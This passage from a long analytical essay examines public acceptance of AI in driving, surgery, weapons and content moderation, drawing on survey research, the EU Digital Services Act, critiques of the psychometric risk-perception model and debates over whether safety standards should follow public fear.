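Horowitz and colleagues also argue that familiarity with a task can make people less willing to hand it over to a machine. An experienced driver has habits and skills to compare with the machine's driving, while someone who already lets others drive has less to give up. In 2020, 42% of people who had never used ride-hailing apps supported autonomous vehicles, compared with over 60% of those who had used them before the pandemic. People without a driving licence were also somewhat more supportive than those with one (2.52 against 2.37), but only 123 people had no licence and the difference could be due to chance.

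Each step up in how often people had used ride-hailing went with 0.19 points more support for autonomous vehicles, 0.15 more for autonomous weapons and 0.09 more for autonomous surgery. Letting a stranger drive doesn't prepare people to let a drone choose its targets, so these results may be weaker evidence about delegation than they seem. A simpler explanation for all three is that people who try new apps tend to like new technology.

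Horowitz and colleagues expected more support for autonomous surgery than for autonomous vehicles, because patients already leave operations to someone else. They found no significant difference, which is further evidence against the delegation theory, the idea that people tolerate medical AI because they have already given up control.

#### Why the surveys can't show that exposure changes minds

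These links between experience and acceptance may exist because people who already like AI use it more, or because something else, such as a technical job, leads to both. *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) cites an American survey in which 57% of people who had heard a lot about driverless cars said they would ride in one, compared with 38% of those who had heard a little and 23% who had heard nothing. News about the cars might have persuaded people, but those who already wanted to ride in one had more reason to read it.

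Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 690 local officials in the United States has the same limitation. Officials who used more AI were more supportive of autonomous vehicles and autonomous surgery. They also supported the vehicles more than the surgery even though they worried more about the vehicles' safety, the opposite of what perceived danger alone would predict.

The 2018 and 2020 surveys don't solve the problem, because Horowitz and colleagues questioned different people each time. The surveys can show that average opinion in the country changed, but not whose mind changed or why. They offer little evidence that people become more supportive of AI as it spreads. Support fell for AI in surgery, weapons and cyber defence, and the small rise for vehicles was not significant. Worry about the safety of AI surgery eased slightly over the same two years, so growing worry doesn't explain why support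 for it fell.

To isolate the effect of exposure, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they gained experience, and compare them with similar people who gained none. They could do this with driverless taxis, which have arrived in some cities but not others. Moderation is harder to study this way because almost all social media users have already been exposed to it. Researchers could instead show a random group of users everything the software removed from their feeds in a week, which would correct the lopsided experience described above.

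### Disagreement about what should stay up

People largely agree that a car should not hit a pedestrian and that a surgeon should not cut the wrong artery, but they agree much less about which posts a platform should delete. A person could therefore reject AI moderation because they disagree with the rules it applies, even if it applies them without error.

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) compared how a decision and the choice of who makes it affect perceived legitimacy. The researchers showed each of 93 American Facebook users four real posts that might count as hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence. Each post came with a randomly chosen decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers attributed one decision each to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a jury of users. Participants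 then answered five questions about the process, such as whether it was trustworthy and whether Facebook should keep using it. The answers add up to a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

Agreement with the decision could move the score by about 7.4 points. The largest difference between processes was 1.8 points, between the expert panel and the algorithm. So whether people agreed with the decision mattered about four times as much to them as whether experts or software had made it. The algorithm scored 0.8 points below the contractors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

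This ratio probably overstates how much disagreement matters in everyday moderation, because Pan and colleagues selected nine sharply divisive posts from an initial 58 and left out spam, which almost everyone wants removed. With 93 participants, they could also have missed a moderate difference between algorithms and contractors.

Participants' comments help to explain why algorithms didn't do better. When participants compared the four processes, 51% named the algorithm as the most impartial, but 34% named it as the least trustworthy, about as many as named the contractors (35%). The common complaint was that software can't follow nuance and context. A third of participants commented on how well algorithms perform, while 2% commented on how well contractors do. People evidently believed that algorithms were impartial but doubted that they could moderate content well.

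#### Whose standards does the software apply?

In the comment sections of the news site AOL, human moderators' decisions were no closer to users' views than the AI's were. This is evidence against the idea that people reject AI moderation because it applies standards they don't share. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) analysed how 863 registered users judged ten real comments that contained violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content or private information about someone. The users didn't know what the site's AI or its professional moderators had decided.

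Users wanted to keep 66% of the comments. The AI had let 70% appear without waiting for approval, while the professionals approved 50%. Users agreed with the AI 65% of the time and with the professionals 54% of the time. Both rates are not far above chance, which would produce 56% agreement with the AI and 50% with the professionals, given how many comments each side kept.

The users' reasons suggest that they often disagreed about the threshold for removal rather than the facts. In 35% of their decisions to keep a comment, they said it was toxic, but not toxic enough to remove. In another 38%, they said it wasn't toxic at all. They appealed to free speech or a similar principle in only 8% of these decisions.

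Ten comments are too few to rank AI above professionals in general, and the AI's decision was only provisional, since a moderator checked every comment it published. OpenWeb, the company behind the comment system, also ran the survey. But the results show that putting humans in charge doesn't guarantee decisions that users agree with. Disagreement over the rules can explain why moderation is unpopular whoever does it, but it can't easily explain why Kreps and colleagues' respondents liked it even less without humans.

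### Human, AI and mixed moderators

Experiments that attribute the same decision to different moderators can separate objections to AI itself from objections to its decisions. *When AI moderates online content* (2022) reports one in which 676 participants saw posts that might contain hate speech or suicidal thoughts. They were told that an AI, a human or both together had flagged each post or left it alone. Participants trusted the AI as much as the human. Their trust depended on which idea about machines came to mind when they learned that an AI had decided. It also rose when they could give the system feedback, because they felt they had more influence.

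In *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022) tested this in a more realistic setting by building a simulated social network that people used for two days. According to Newswise's *Users question AI’s ability to moderate online harassment*, nearly 400 people took part, believing they were trying out a new platform. They saw a harassing comment that had been moderated. The comment was either clearly abusive or ambiguous, and the site attributed the moderation to other users, an AI or nobody in particular. Participants questioned the AI more than the other moderators, but only when the comment was ambiguous.

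That result fits the complaints about nuance in Pan and colleagues' study and resembles patients' worry that a medical AI will miss what is different about them. In both settings, people accept that the machine can handle standard cases but doubt that it will recognise an exception.

Other research is mixed. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) cites several studies in which users preferred human moderators, partly because they expected humans to recognise emotions better. It also cites several in which the type of moderator made no significant difference to perceived fairness, transparency or trust. The results might differ partly because some studies used more ambiguous posts than others.

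These experiments seem to contradict the sharp fall in support that Kreps and colleagues found because the studies asked about different things. People who see an AI remove an obvious insult can judge the removal on its merits, but if they read that AI will replace human judgment in moderation, they have to imagine every decision it might make, including the hard ones, with nobody to correct it. They could sensibly approve of most individual removals and still oppose the policy.

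### The chance to argue back

A person whose post is removed can't avoid the harm through skill or care, as a driver can by braking, but they have some control if they can argue their case to somebody who listens. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed that people want humans to review algorithmic decisions because humans seem easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human review. Participants also valued interaction with a reviewer because it let them influence the outcome and make sure the reviewer had understood.

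Controllability may therefore matter more in moderation than it did for driverless taxis, because a user can plead with a human moderator but not with a filter. But the evidence is only correlational, and the study was about algorithmic decisions in general.

Offering an appeal may not be enough to restore the feeling of control. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes a large online experiment in which people contested moderation decisions through different kinds of appeal. None of the designs gave people a greater sense of control, or made the process seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, than having no appeal at all. In their appeals, people objected to the decision, the system's inconsistency, the use of automation and the very idea of moderating content, and a better complaint form can't answer that last objection.

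People who depend on their accounts have more at stake in content moderation. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* studies activists, sex workers, sex educators and LGBTQIA+ users who had lost content or accounts, and finds serious gaps in the automated appeals they used to try to recover them. These users are not typical, but they know more about appeals than survey participants who have never needed one.

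Distrust of the platforms could explain much of this. A quarter of Pan and colleagues' participants thought contractors would carry out the platform's agenda, and 16% thought a platform could build its biases into an algorithm. Only 2% had such worries about expert panels or juries. Yet few participants who preferred experts gave independence as a reason; they mostly mentioned training and knowledge. Researchers could test distrust more directly by describing the same moderation software as belonging to Facebook, a newspaper or a public library.

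### The rules in Europe

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) allows a platform to remove a post without human involvement, but it gives the author rights afterwards. Article 17 requires the platform to send the author a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must identify the law or platform rule behind the decision, disclose any use of automated tools to find the post or decide on it, and explain how to challenge the removal. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform can't use automated tools alone to decide complaints, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

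The Act sets no maximum error rate, although platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated tools are. It regulates moderation mainly through procedure, whereas the rules for self-driving cars compare the machine's performance with a human driver's. Regulating through procedure makes sense where people disagree about what counts as an error.

Having humans review only complaints also requires far fewer people. At five minutes a post, a platform would need about 10,400 reviewers on eight-hour shifts to check a million posts a day. If 1,000 users complained each day, about ten reviewers could handle their cases. However, users who don't complain would never reach a human, and "supervision" doesn't necessarily mean that somebody reads each complaint carefully. As with targets in the Iran war, approval could become a formality if software drafts the answers and staff have only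 seconds to check them.

The duty to give reasons may help people object to decisions more than it helps them accept AI. Beliefs about transparency did not explain the low support in Kreps and colleagues' experiment. But a user who learns that software misclassified a quotation as a threat can say so in a complaint, and a reviewer can correct the mistake.

Platforms divide moderation between software and people in different ways. In AOL's comment sections, OpenWeb's AI publishes some comments at once and holds others for approval, and a paid moderator then makes the final decision on each. Large social networks rely more on software to find posts to remove. Facebook has advertised that it removes 97% of hate speech before any user flags it, according to Kreps and colleagues, though this figure doesn't measure how often a person confirmed the removal.

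A right to complain also does little for users who can't find the form. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had made it too hard to report illegal content and challenge decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that their owner, Meta, then offered changes, which the Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026. Meta has four months to comply. Users will be able to reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

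Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an outside body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, employs professional reviewers who examine decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and several other platforms. The platform then decides whether to reverse its decision, as the Appeals Centre's *New EU Digital Right* page explains. A user can therefore win the case and still not get the post back. Meta's new commitments also do not solve the problem of wrongful account suspensions, according to Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026).

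## How much the psychometric model explains

In some studies, the psychometric model explains 60% to 80% of the variation in perceived risk. Critics put the figure at about 20%. Both can be right, because the higher figures come from comparing the average ratings of different hazards, while the lower one mostly concerns disagreements between people about the same hazard. Dread might explain why the public as a whole worries more about armed drones than about cars, without helping to predict which of two neighbours worries more about drones.

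### How averaging hides disagreement

Suppose that four people rate three uses of AI from 1 to 7. In each cell of this invented example, the first number is dread and the second is perceived risk:

| | AI diagnosis | Driverless taxi | Armed drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5, 5 | 6, 2 | 3, 7 |
| Ben | 5, 1 | 2, 6 | 3, 3 |
| Clara | 1, 5 | 2, 2 | 7, 7 |
| David | 1, 1 | 6, 6 | 7, 3 |
| **Average** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |

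The averages lie exactly on a straight line, so a researcher who analysed only the bottom row would report that dread explains 100% of the variation in perceived risk. But Anna and Ben each gave their lowest risk score to the use they dreaded most. Across all twelve pairs of ratings, the correlation is 0.14, so dread explains about 2% of the variation. Among the four ratings of the drone, dread and risk are unrelated.

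The line looks so neat because averaging cancels out personal differences and leaves the small tendency the group shares. Averages are suitable for studying that tendency, but they don't show that a person who dreads drones more than other people do must also think drones are riskier. Drawing that conclusion is known as the ecological fallacy.

### From averages to individuals

Slovic and colleagues checked how much their own results depended on averaging. They went back to the ratings of 30 hazards by 95 League members, students and Active Club members. They first correlated the average ratings across the 30 hazards. Then they took one hazard at a time, correlated the ratings across the 95 people, and averaged the 30 results:

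| Correlation of perceived risk with | Average ratings, across hazards | Individual ratings, within a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Controllability | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Familiarity | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Desire for less risk | 0.81 | 0.43 |

Dread accounted for 46% of the variation between the averages (0.68²) but less than 4% of the variation between people. Controllability had almost no relationship with perceived risk in either calculation, which counts against explaining reactions to self-driving cars by loss of control.

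Low correlations across individuals don't necessarily count against the psychometric model. Slovic and colleagues point out that people make careless mistakes and use rating scales differently, and averaging removes much of this noise. If everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't explain why some people think it's riskier than others do, even if dread is why they all think it's risky.

Using all the scales together explains more. Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the “Psychometric Paradigm”*, surveyed 131 residents of Norwich, England, and found that most of the scales were still related to perceived risk at the individual level. A review by Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005), *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, reports that the nine scales explained 24% of the variation between people on average, and between 6% and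 41% for particular hazards. In the Italian survey of digital hazards, dread alone explained a similar share (22%) of the variation in people's risk ratings for generative AI.

In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), Lennart Sjöberg considers about 20% a more realistic estimate of the model's explanatory power and attributes the higher figures to averaging. Sjöberg had called the model "probably the leading contender in the field" in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), so the criticism is that the best available theory leaves most individual differences unexplained.

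### Explaining hazards or explaining people

The best reply from the psychometric model's defenders is that critics changed two things at once. Willis and colleagues explain that researchers who stop averaging ratings across people usually also switch from asking why pesticides seem riskier than bicycles to asking why one person thinks pesticides are riskier than another person does. A fairer test would still compare hazards, but separately for each person.

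Willis and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment in which 96 participants judged the riskiness of 32 unnamed hazards from descriptions of seven qualities. The qualities explained a median of 94% of the variation in average judgments. When the researchers analysed each person separately, the median was still 69%, though individual figures ranged from 27% to 98%. The figures would probably be lower for real hazards, because these participants had little except the seven qualities to judge by.

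The Norwich data are less favourable to the model. When researchers compared the 13 hazards separately for each person, the average strength of the correlation between perceived risk and a scale was 0.28, against 0.53 for the averaged ratings. In *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) used one set of ratings from Santiago, Chile, and found that dropping the averages and comparing people instead of hazards each lowered the explained variation by similar amounts. Sjöberg is therefore right that averaging makes the model look stronger, but removing it accounts for perhaps only half of the fall to 20%.

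The model's inventors wanted to know why society treats some hazards differently from others. Comparing AI in cars, weapons, medicine and content moderation raises the same kind of question, so the low figures for individuals are no reason to abandon the model here. Its weak prediction of acceptable risk in the 2013 replication is more worrying, because that result came from comparing hazards.

Averages can also mislead a regulator about what the public thinks. If half the public rates the acceptability of autonomous surgery at 1 out of 7 and the other half at 7, the average of 4 makes people look indifferent. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating Sociological and Psychological Approaches to Public Perceptions of Environmental Risks*, found that at least 85% of the Norwich residents rated the riskiness of nuclear power at 3 or more out of 5, but their ratings of car driving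 were spread across the whole scale. If people disagree that much about the risk of ordinary driving, they probably also disagree about what a driverless car should improve on.

### Qualities the scales leave out

Sjöberg also thinks the usual scales miss an important quality, whether people see a technology as interfering with nature. *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (2000) reported one survey about nuclear waste and another about a Chernobyl-like accident. Tampering with nature predicted perceived risk much better than the traditional dimensions did. When all of them were in the same equation, the traditional dimensions lost most or all of their predictive power.

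Adding the quality still left most of the disagreement between people unexplained, as in studies without it. According to Willis and colleagues, the quality and the traditional factors together explained 28% of the variation in perceived risk for nuclear waste and 20% for the accident.

The omission may matter more for AI than for nuclear waste, since unnaturalness had the largest weight in Eriksson and colleagues' five-quality model of how organisations use AI. But "unnatural" is ambiguous. Sjöberg's factor combined unnatural with immoral, and a person who calls a robot surgeon unnatural may mean that hospitals shouldn't use one.

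The questionnaires can also miss whose risk people have in mind. Sjöberg reports that people usually see a risk as larger for others than for themselves, especially when they think they can control it. A representative Swedish survey in 1999 found this gap clearly for information technology, which was surprising because it is more typical of smoking and drinking. People evidently thought they could protect themselves from computer viruses and credit-card fraud better than others could.

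This may help explain why controllability did so badly in the table above. The original questionnaire asked about everyone an activity might kill, so people who felt safe driving had no way to say so. A survey about self-driving cars should therefore ask separately about the danger to the respondent and to other people.

### Is dread a cause or a complaint?

If people who dread autonomous weapons also think them risky, at least three explanations are possible. Dread may make the weapons seem riskier. People may dread them because they already think them risky, which Sjöberg considers more likely. Or people may disapprove of the weapons for another reason, such as a belief that machines have no right to kill, and express it by rating them badly on every scale. In that case, explaining the disapproval by dread would be circular.

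The dread question makes this harder to settle because it asks whether people in general can think about a risk calmly. Someone who is relaxed about nuclear power may still answer "dread" because of its reputation. *Specifying Factors in Radiation Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 2000) measured fear on a separate scale and found that it was only weakly related to perceived risk.

In the same study, Sjöberg explained perceived risk well with a model that included people's attitudes and their perceptions of radiation risk. The better fit comes partly from choosing predictors that resemble what they predict, since someone who thinks radiation is dangerous will naturally think a reactor is dangerous too.

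Slovic and colleagues proposed an experiment to get closer to causes. Researchers would invent hazards and independently vary qualities such as catastrophic potential, scientific uncertainty and benefit. They could also change a hazard's name but keep its qualities the same. If people judged a "surgical robot" and an "armed drone" with identical descriptions very differently, the listed qualities could not fully explain the difference. Slovic and colleagues admit that some combinations would be unrealistic and that people might find abstract profiles hard to judge. Reading that others dread a hazard also doesn't necessarily make people dread it themselves.

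A better experiment would change one fact and measure how the ratings change. Researchers could tell a random half of participants that a fleet of delivery robots shares one program, so a single fault could disable or crash all of them at once, and tell the other half that the programs are independent. Both descriptions would give the same expected number of injuries. If participants told about the shared program accepted the robots less, catastrophic potential would be a cause of lower acceptance.

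To test for rationalisation, the researchers could give a third group the same safety information as the second, but add that the manufacturer had cheated on its taxes. Tax fraud doesn't make a robot more frightening or harder to avoid. If ratings of dread and control got worse anyway, those scales would partly be measuring dislike. (Some participants might reasonably suspect that a company that lies about its taxes also lies about safety, so the experiment should ask about that too.)

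### Do the two factors hold up?

The division into dread risk and unknown risk is less stable than its long history suggests. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) reports factor analyses of how Americans saw COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatality fell on one factor for all four topics, and the two scales on what the public and scientists know fell on another. But lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for two of the four.

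These analyses show that a single "dread risk" score can combine opinions that vary independently. The passenger in a driverless taxi might feel no dread but also no control, and a regulator who saw only the combined score would not know whether to address dread or the lack of control. The analyses compared people's ratings of one disease or vaccine at a time, so they don't show that control would vary separately from dread in a comparison of many hazards.

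A much larger comparison of hazards also raises doubts about the familiar two-factor map, because its results look more like one large factor and several small ones. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, which rate 1,004 possible sources of risk, from vaccination to artificial intelligence, on nine scales. The first two dimensions accounted for almost 80% of the variation in the ratings, much as in earlier studies, but most of that came from the first, which resembled dread. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth, and newness and lack of knowledge were related to the first dimension at least as closely as to the second.

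Hussain and colleagues also tested whether language could predict perceived risk without any rating scales. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a word means. A computer derives them either from the company a word keeps in large amounts of text, or from free associations, the words that come to mind when people see it. For each method, the researchers fitted a model to most of the risks and used it to predict the average perceived risk of the rest:

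| Information used | Variation in average perceived risk explained |
|---|---|
| Nine rating scales | 81.8% |
| Free associations | 74.9% |
| Best text embedding | 71.9% |
| Text and free associations | 79.4% |
| Nine scales and free associations | 91.0% |

The best combination of embeddings did about as well as the nine scales, although it was given no ratings of how controllable or deadly each hazard was. Language may contain that information indirectly. Adding the associations to the scales also improved predictions, and further analysis suggested that the associations captured more about emotion and about how common a word is. So the scales capture most, but not all, of what makes one hazard seem riskier than another.

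This study is less vulnerable to circularity than most others because one group of 1,506 people rated risk and a separate group of 2,360 rated the nine qualities. One participant's personal dislike of pesticides therefore could not raise both scores, although a dislike shared by most people still could.

The Norms can't be used to compare AI across domains, however. Each entry is one or two words long, so "artificial intelligence" covers both chess programs and AI-guided missiles. Hussain and colleagues finished collecting the ratings in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and analysed only averages.

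### Similarity, worldviews and trust

The success of free associations fits Johnson and Tversky's idea that people judge a new risk by what it resembles. In their study, people compared 18 hazards, and the answers sorted the hazards into groups such as accidents, violent acts, diseases and technological disasters. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the painkiller Tylenol. After someone poisoned it, people became afraid of other over-the-counter medicines, but not of foods, which a criminal could have poisoned just as easily.

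On this account, people might group driverless cars with accidents and autonomous weapons with violent acts, even if both used the same software. A crash would then damage the reputation of other driverless cars more than that of autonomous weapons. But similarity is a flexible explanation. Another study found that people judged nuclear power to be much like other electric power, perhaps just because both produce electricity. Researchers would need to measure resemblances before an accident, because afterwards it is too easy to find one that fits the public's reaction.

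The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected in 1982 that the psychometric approach leaves out society. In their cultural theory, people fear whatever threatens the social order they prefer. As Marris and colleagues describe it, hierarchists trust official experts and worry about disorder, egalitarians distrust concentrated power, individualists resent restrictions on free exchange, and fatalists feel that others make the decisions. A hierarchist might accept an autonomous weapon because the army has approved it, while an egalitarian might object to automated moderation because a giant company controls it.

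Marris and colleagues tested cultural theory with 201 people in Norfolk. Each worldview was associated with roughly the fears the theory predicts, but worldviews explained at most 14% of the variation in perceived risk, while the psychometric scales explained up to 50%. The scales had an advantage because they measure how people see the hazard itself, whereas the worldview questions are about society in general, so even 14% is not trivial.

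Some cultural theorists, including Michael Thompson, believe that people adopt different worldviews as they move between institutions. The same person might defer to authority in a hospital and distrust it on Facebook. These shifts could explain why people accept AI in one domain and reject it in another, but a questionnaire that assigns each person a single, permanent worldview would miss them.

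The legal scholar Dan Kahan has since developed the theory into "cultural cognition", the idea that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of their group. In a 2009 experiment on nanotechnology, Kahan and colleagues found that people with different worldviews disagreed more after reading the same balanced information. If people respond to AI the same way, publishing crash statistics could widen disagreements about self-driving cars, though this is less certain for a technology that people can try themselves.

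Sjöberg reports that trust in institutions typically accounts for only about 10% of the variation in perceived risk. Some studies may find a stronger link because they measure trust and risk with similar questions. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that trust in science matters more than trust in organisations. For example, someone can believe that a regulator is honest but doubt that anyone knows enough to predict what an AI will do.

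This doesn't contradict the taxi experiments, because those students rated their trust in the taxi's driving, not in an institution. A regulator's good reputation might reassure them much less.

### Germany and China

Most of these theories would lead one to expect differences between countries. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, gave 52 people in Germany and 60 in China the same 71 statements about AI that they had used in their larger German survey. The scores again run from −100 to +100:

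| In ten years, AI… | Risk, China | Risk, Germany | Benefit, China | Benefit, Germany | Value, China | Value, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| carries out medical diagnoses | −10.0 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 41.7 | 53.3 | 45.8 |
| independently drives automobiles | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 47.2 | 46.2 | 36.1 |
| decides on medical treatments | 20.0 | 36.4 | 23.3 | 36.4 | 30.0 | 15.2 |
| determines warfare | 37.0 | 71.1 | 22.2 | −18.8 | −33.3 | −60.4 |
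| Average of all 71 statements | 3.5 | 18.4 | 21.5 | 7.1 | 19.7 | −11.9 |

Chinese participants were more positive, and they weighed risk and benefit about equally. Ten extra points of risk lowered their rating of overall value by 4.6 points, and ten extra points of benefit raised it by 4.8. For Germans, the figures were 3.4 and 7.2. Risk and benefit together explained 84% of the variation between statements in Germany but 63% in China, so something else seems to matter more to the Chinese participants than to the Germans. Brauner and colleagues suggest trust in the government, which they did not measure.

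Warfare is an exception to the Chinese pattern. With a risk of 37.0 and a benefit of 22.2, the equation for China predicts a value of about +4 (10.3 − 0.463 × 37.0 + 0.484 × 22.2), but the actual value was −33.3. Chinese participants may have had a moral objection that neither rating captured. But only about 13 people rated each statement, so chance could account for much of the gap.

The samples were also far from representative. Brauner and colleagues recruited participants through their personal networks, and most were young and well educated. This matters because participants in their larger, representative German survey valued AI diagnosis, driving and treatment decisions each about 30 points lower than the small German sample did. For these three statements, the two German samples differed at least twice as much as the small German sample and the Chinese one did.

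The four uses nevertheless ranked in the same order in all three samples, with diagnosis first, followed by driving, treatment decisions and warfare. People's ranking of these uses may therefore generalise better than how much they like any one of them. Agreement between the countries was weaker across all 71 statements, where the correlation between Chinese and German values was 0.63, so the German values would explain only about 40% of the variation in the Chinese values.

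## Should safety standards follow public risk perceptions?

Survey respondents in Korea and China implicitly asked for self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but none of the main legal benchmarks requires that. Either the regulators are too lax or the public asks for too much. Surveys can explain why people want more safety from one machine than from another, but not whether they should get it. Lawyers, psychologists and philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly in debates about nuclear power, pesticides and guns.

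### The case for correcting the public

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that public fear is a poor guide to danger. People judge a risk by how easily an example comes to mind, so they tend to overestimate deaths from tornadoes and murder and underestimate deaths from diabetes. They also think about how terrible an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) describes Sunstein's remedy as delegating decisions to experts who are insulated from politics and compare costs with benefits. Dan Kahan, who disagrees with both Sunstein and Stephen Breyer, then a US Supreme Court justice, wrote in the Balkinization blog post *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005) that Breyer also wanted insulated experts to regulate risk.

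The case against following public risk perceptions depends on what else the money for safety could buy. Suppose a regulator can impose one of two rules, each of which would cost industry $100 million a year. Requiring better brakes on delivery vans would prevent 50 deaths a year, at $2 million per death prevented. Requiring a second remote supervisor for every driverless taxi would prevent two, at $50 million each. If the public is frightened of driverless taxis but not of delivery vans, an elected regulator may well choose the supervisors, which would prevent 48 fewer deaths a year for the same money.

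Fear can also cause deaths by keeping a safer technology off the market. People who reject a new machine still face the risks of the old one, which they may overlook because they are used to them.

### The cost of waiting for safer cars

Liu and colleagues used the South Korean rate of 8.5 road deaths per 100,000 people a year, which amounts to 4,250 deaths a year in a country of 50 million. Cars twice as safe as human drivers would prevent 2,125 of those deaths a year if they replaced all driving. If a regulator held these cars back for five years to meet a stricter threshold, about 10,600 more people would die. No fleet replaces all driving at once, but even if the cars took over only a tenth of it, the delay would result in about 1,060 additional deaths.

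This calculation leaves out the benefit of waiting. Suppose that after five years the cars are five times as safe as human drivers and would save 3,400 lives a year at full replacement instead of 2,125. The extra 1,275 lives a year would make up for the 10,600 lost to the delay after a little over eight years. So a stricter threshold could eventually save lives, but only if the cars sold early did not improve. Manufacturers can update the software of cars already on the road, and if the early cars caught up within a few years, the later gains would never make up for the lives lost to the delay.

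Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the American research institute RAND, modelled this choice for the United States in 500 scenarios. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles driven after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers adopt them faster, and they account for 80% of miles after 30 years. But by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives, because they went on sale 20 years later.

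The other scenarios support the same conclusion. According to the abstract of *The Enemy of Good*, waiting until cars were 75% or 90% safer never led to fewer deaths in the long term. At best the number was about the same, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Waiting did no harm only if cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

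That condition looks less implausible now. Waymo's 80% reduction in injury crashes came after only 7.1 million miles, while Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles each year. It got close to the model's "nearly perfect" cars with very little deployment. However, Waymo runs taxis in a few cities that it has prepared for, whereas Kalra and Groves modelled cars that anyone could buy. The example also gives no reason to delay cars once they are that safe.

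When the report came out, Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a start-up that develops self-driving vehicles. RAND disclosed this and denied that it had influenced the work.

### Could an early launch backfire?

Liu and colleagues object that a low threshold may save fewer lives than the model predicts, because people will react to the crashes. In the country above, cars that were twice as safe as human drivers and did a tenth of the driving would still kill about 212 people a year, or four a week. Any of those deaths could make the news, while the 212 people the cars saved would never find out. Liu and colleagues expect people to overreact and refuse to use the cars, which would delay the benefits further.

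Kalra shares this worry, and told RAND that a major backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and might cause the greatest loss of life of all. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

If cars launched early are as safe and popular as cars launched five years later, the early launch saves more lives unless a backlash takes the cars off the road for more than five years. If the chance of such a backlash is only one in four, it would have to last 20 years for the two policies to save the same number of lives on average. If the later cars were safer, a shorter backlash would be enough to cancel out the benefit of launching early.

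Fear of self-driving cars rose after Uber's fatal crash in 2018, the best-known case so far, but driverless taxis still spread to several cities over the following years. The reaction to one death is weak evidence of how the public would react to a large fleet of mediocre cars that killed four people a week.

A regulator who raises the threshold to avoid a backlash treats public fear as something to plan around, whether or not it makes sense. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and the philosopher Sabine Roeser have gone further, arguing that public judgments can reflect important considerations that experts leave out.

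### What a count of deaths leaves out

Three hypothetical fleets of self-driving cars each kill an average of ten people a year. The first kills passengers who chose to ride. The second kills pedestrians in the poor district where the company tests its software. The third kills nobody in most years, but each year there is a 1-in-100 chance that a faulty update will kill 1,000 people in a day. Someone who knows that the expected deaths are equal can still have good reason to object more to the second or third fleet. The pedestrians never agreed to the risk and don't benefit from it, and 1,000 deaths in a day would overwhelm hospitals and could shut down a transport system people depend on.

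Laypeople consider consent, fairness and catastrophe when they judge risk. Slovic wrote that their concept of risk is "much richer than that of experts", and Roeser quotes him with approval in *Ethical Intuitions about Risks*. Accident data can show how many people a technology will kill, but not how much it matters that those deaths are distributed fairly. If no single number expresses acceptable risk, as Fischhoff and colleagues argued, the people who bear the risk have a good claim to decide what is acceptable.

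Roeser accepts that intuition is a bad guide to the size of a risk, but considers it a legitimate and perhaps unavoidable guide to whether the risk is morally acceptable. This conflicts with the common view that emotions are irrational. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Uncertainty, Risk and Moral Emotions* describes the difficulty for social scientists who hold that view but also want to defend lay judgments. The evidence suggests that laypeople judge risks emotionally, so the two positions are hard to reconcile.

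Roeser denies that emotions are irrational. Indignation can draw attention to an unfair risk, and sympathy can draw attention to the people who suffer from it. Roeser's *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* gives justice, equity and autonomy as examples of values that technocratic approaches overlook. But Roeser doesn't want emotion to replace statistics. In a set of slides, Roeser (2019) argues that science should inform moral emotions, so that people don't neglect probabilities, and that moral emotions should inform decisions, so that experts don't neglect complexity.

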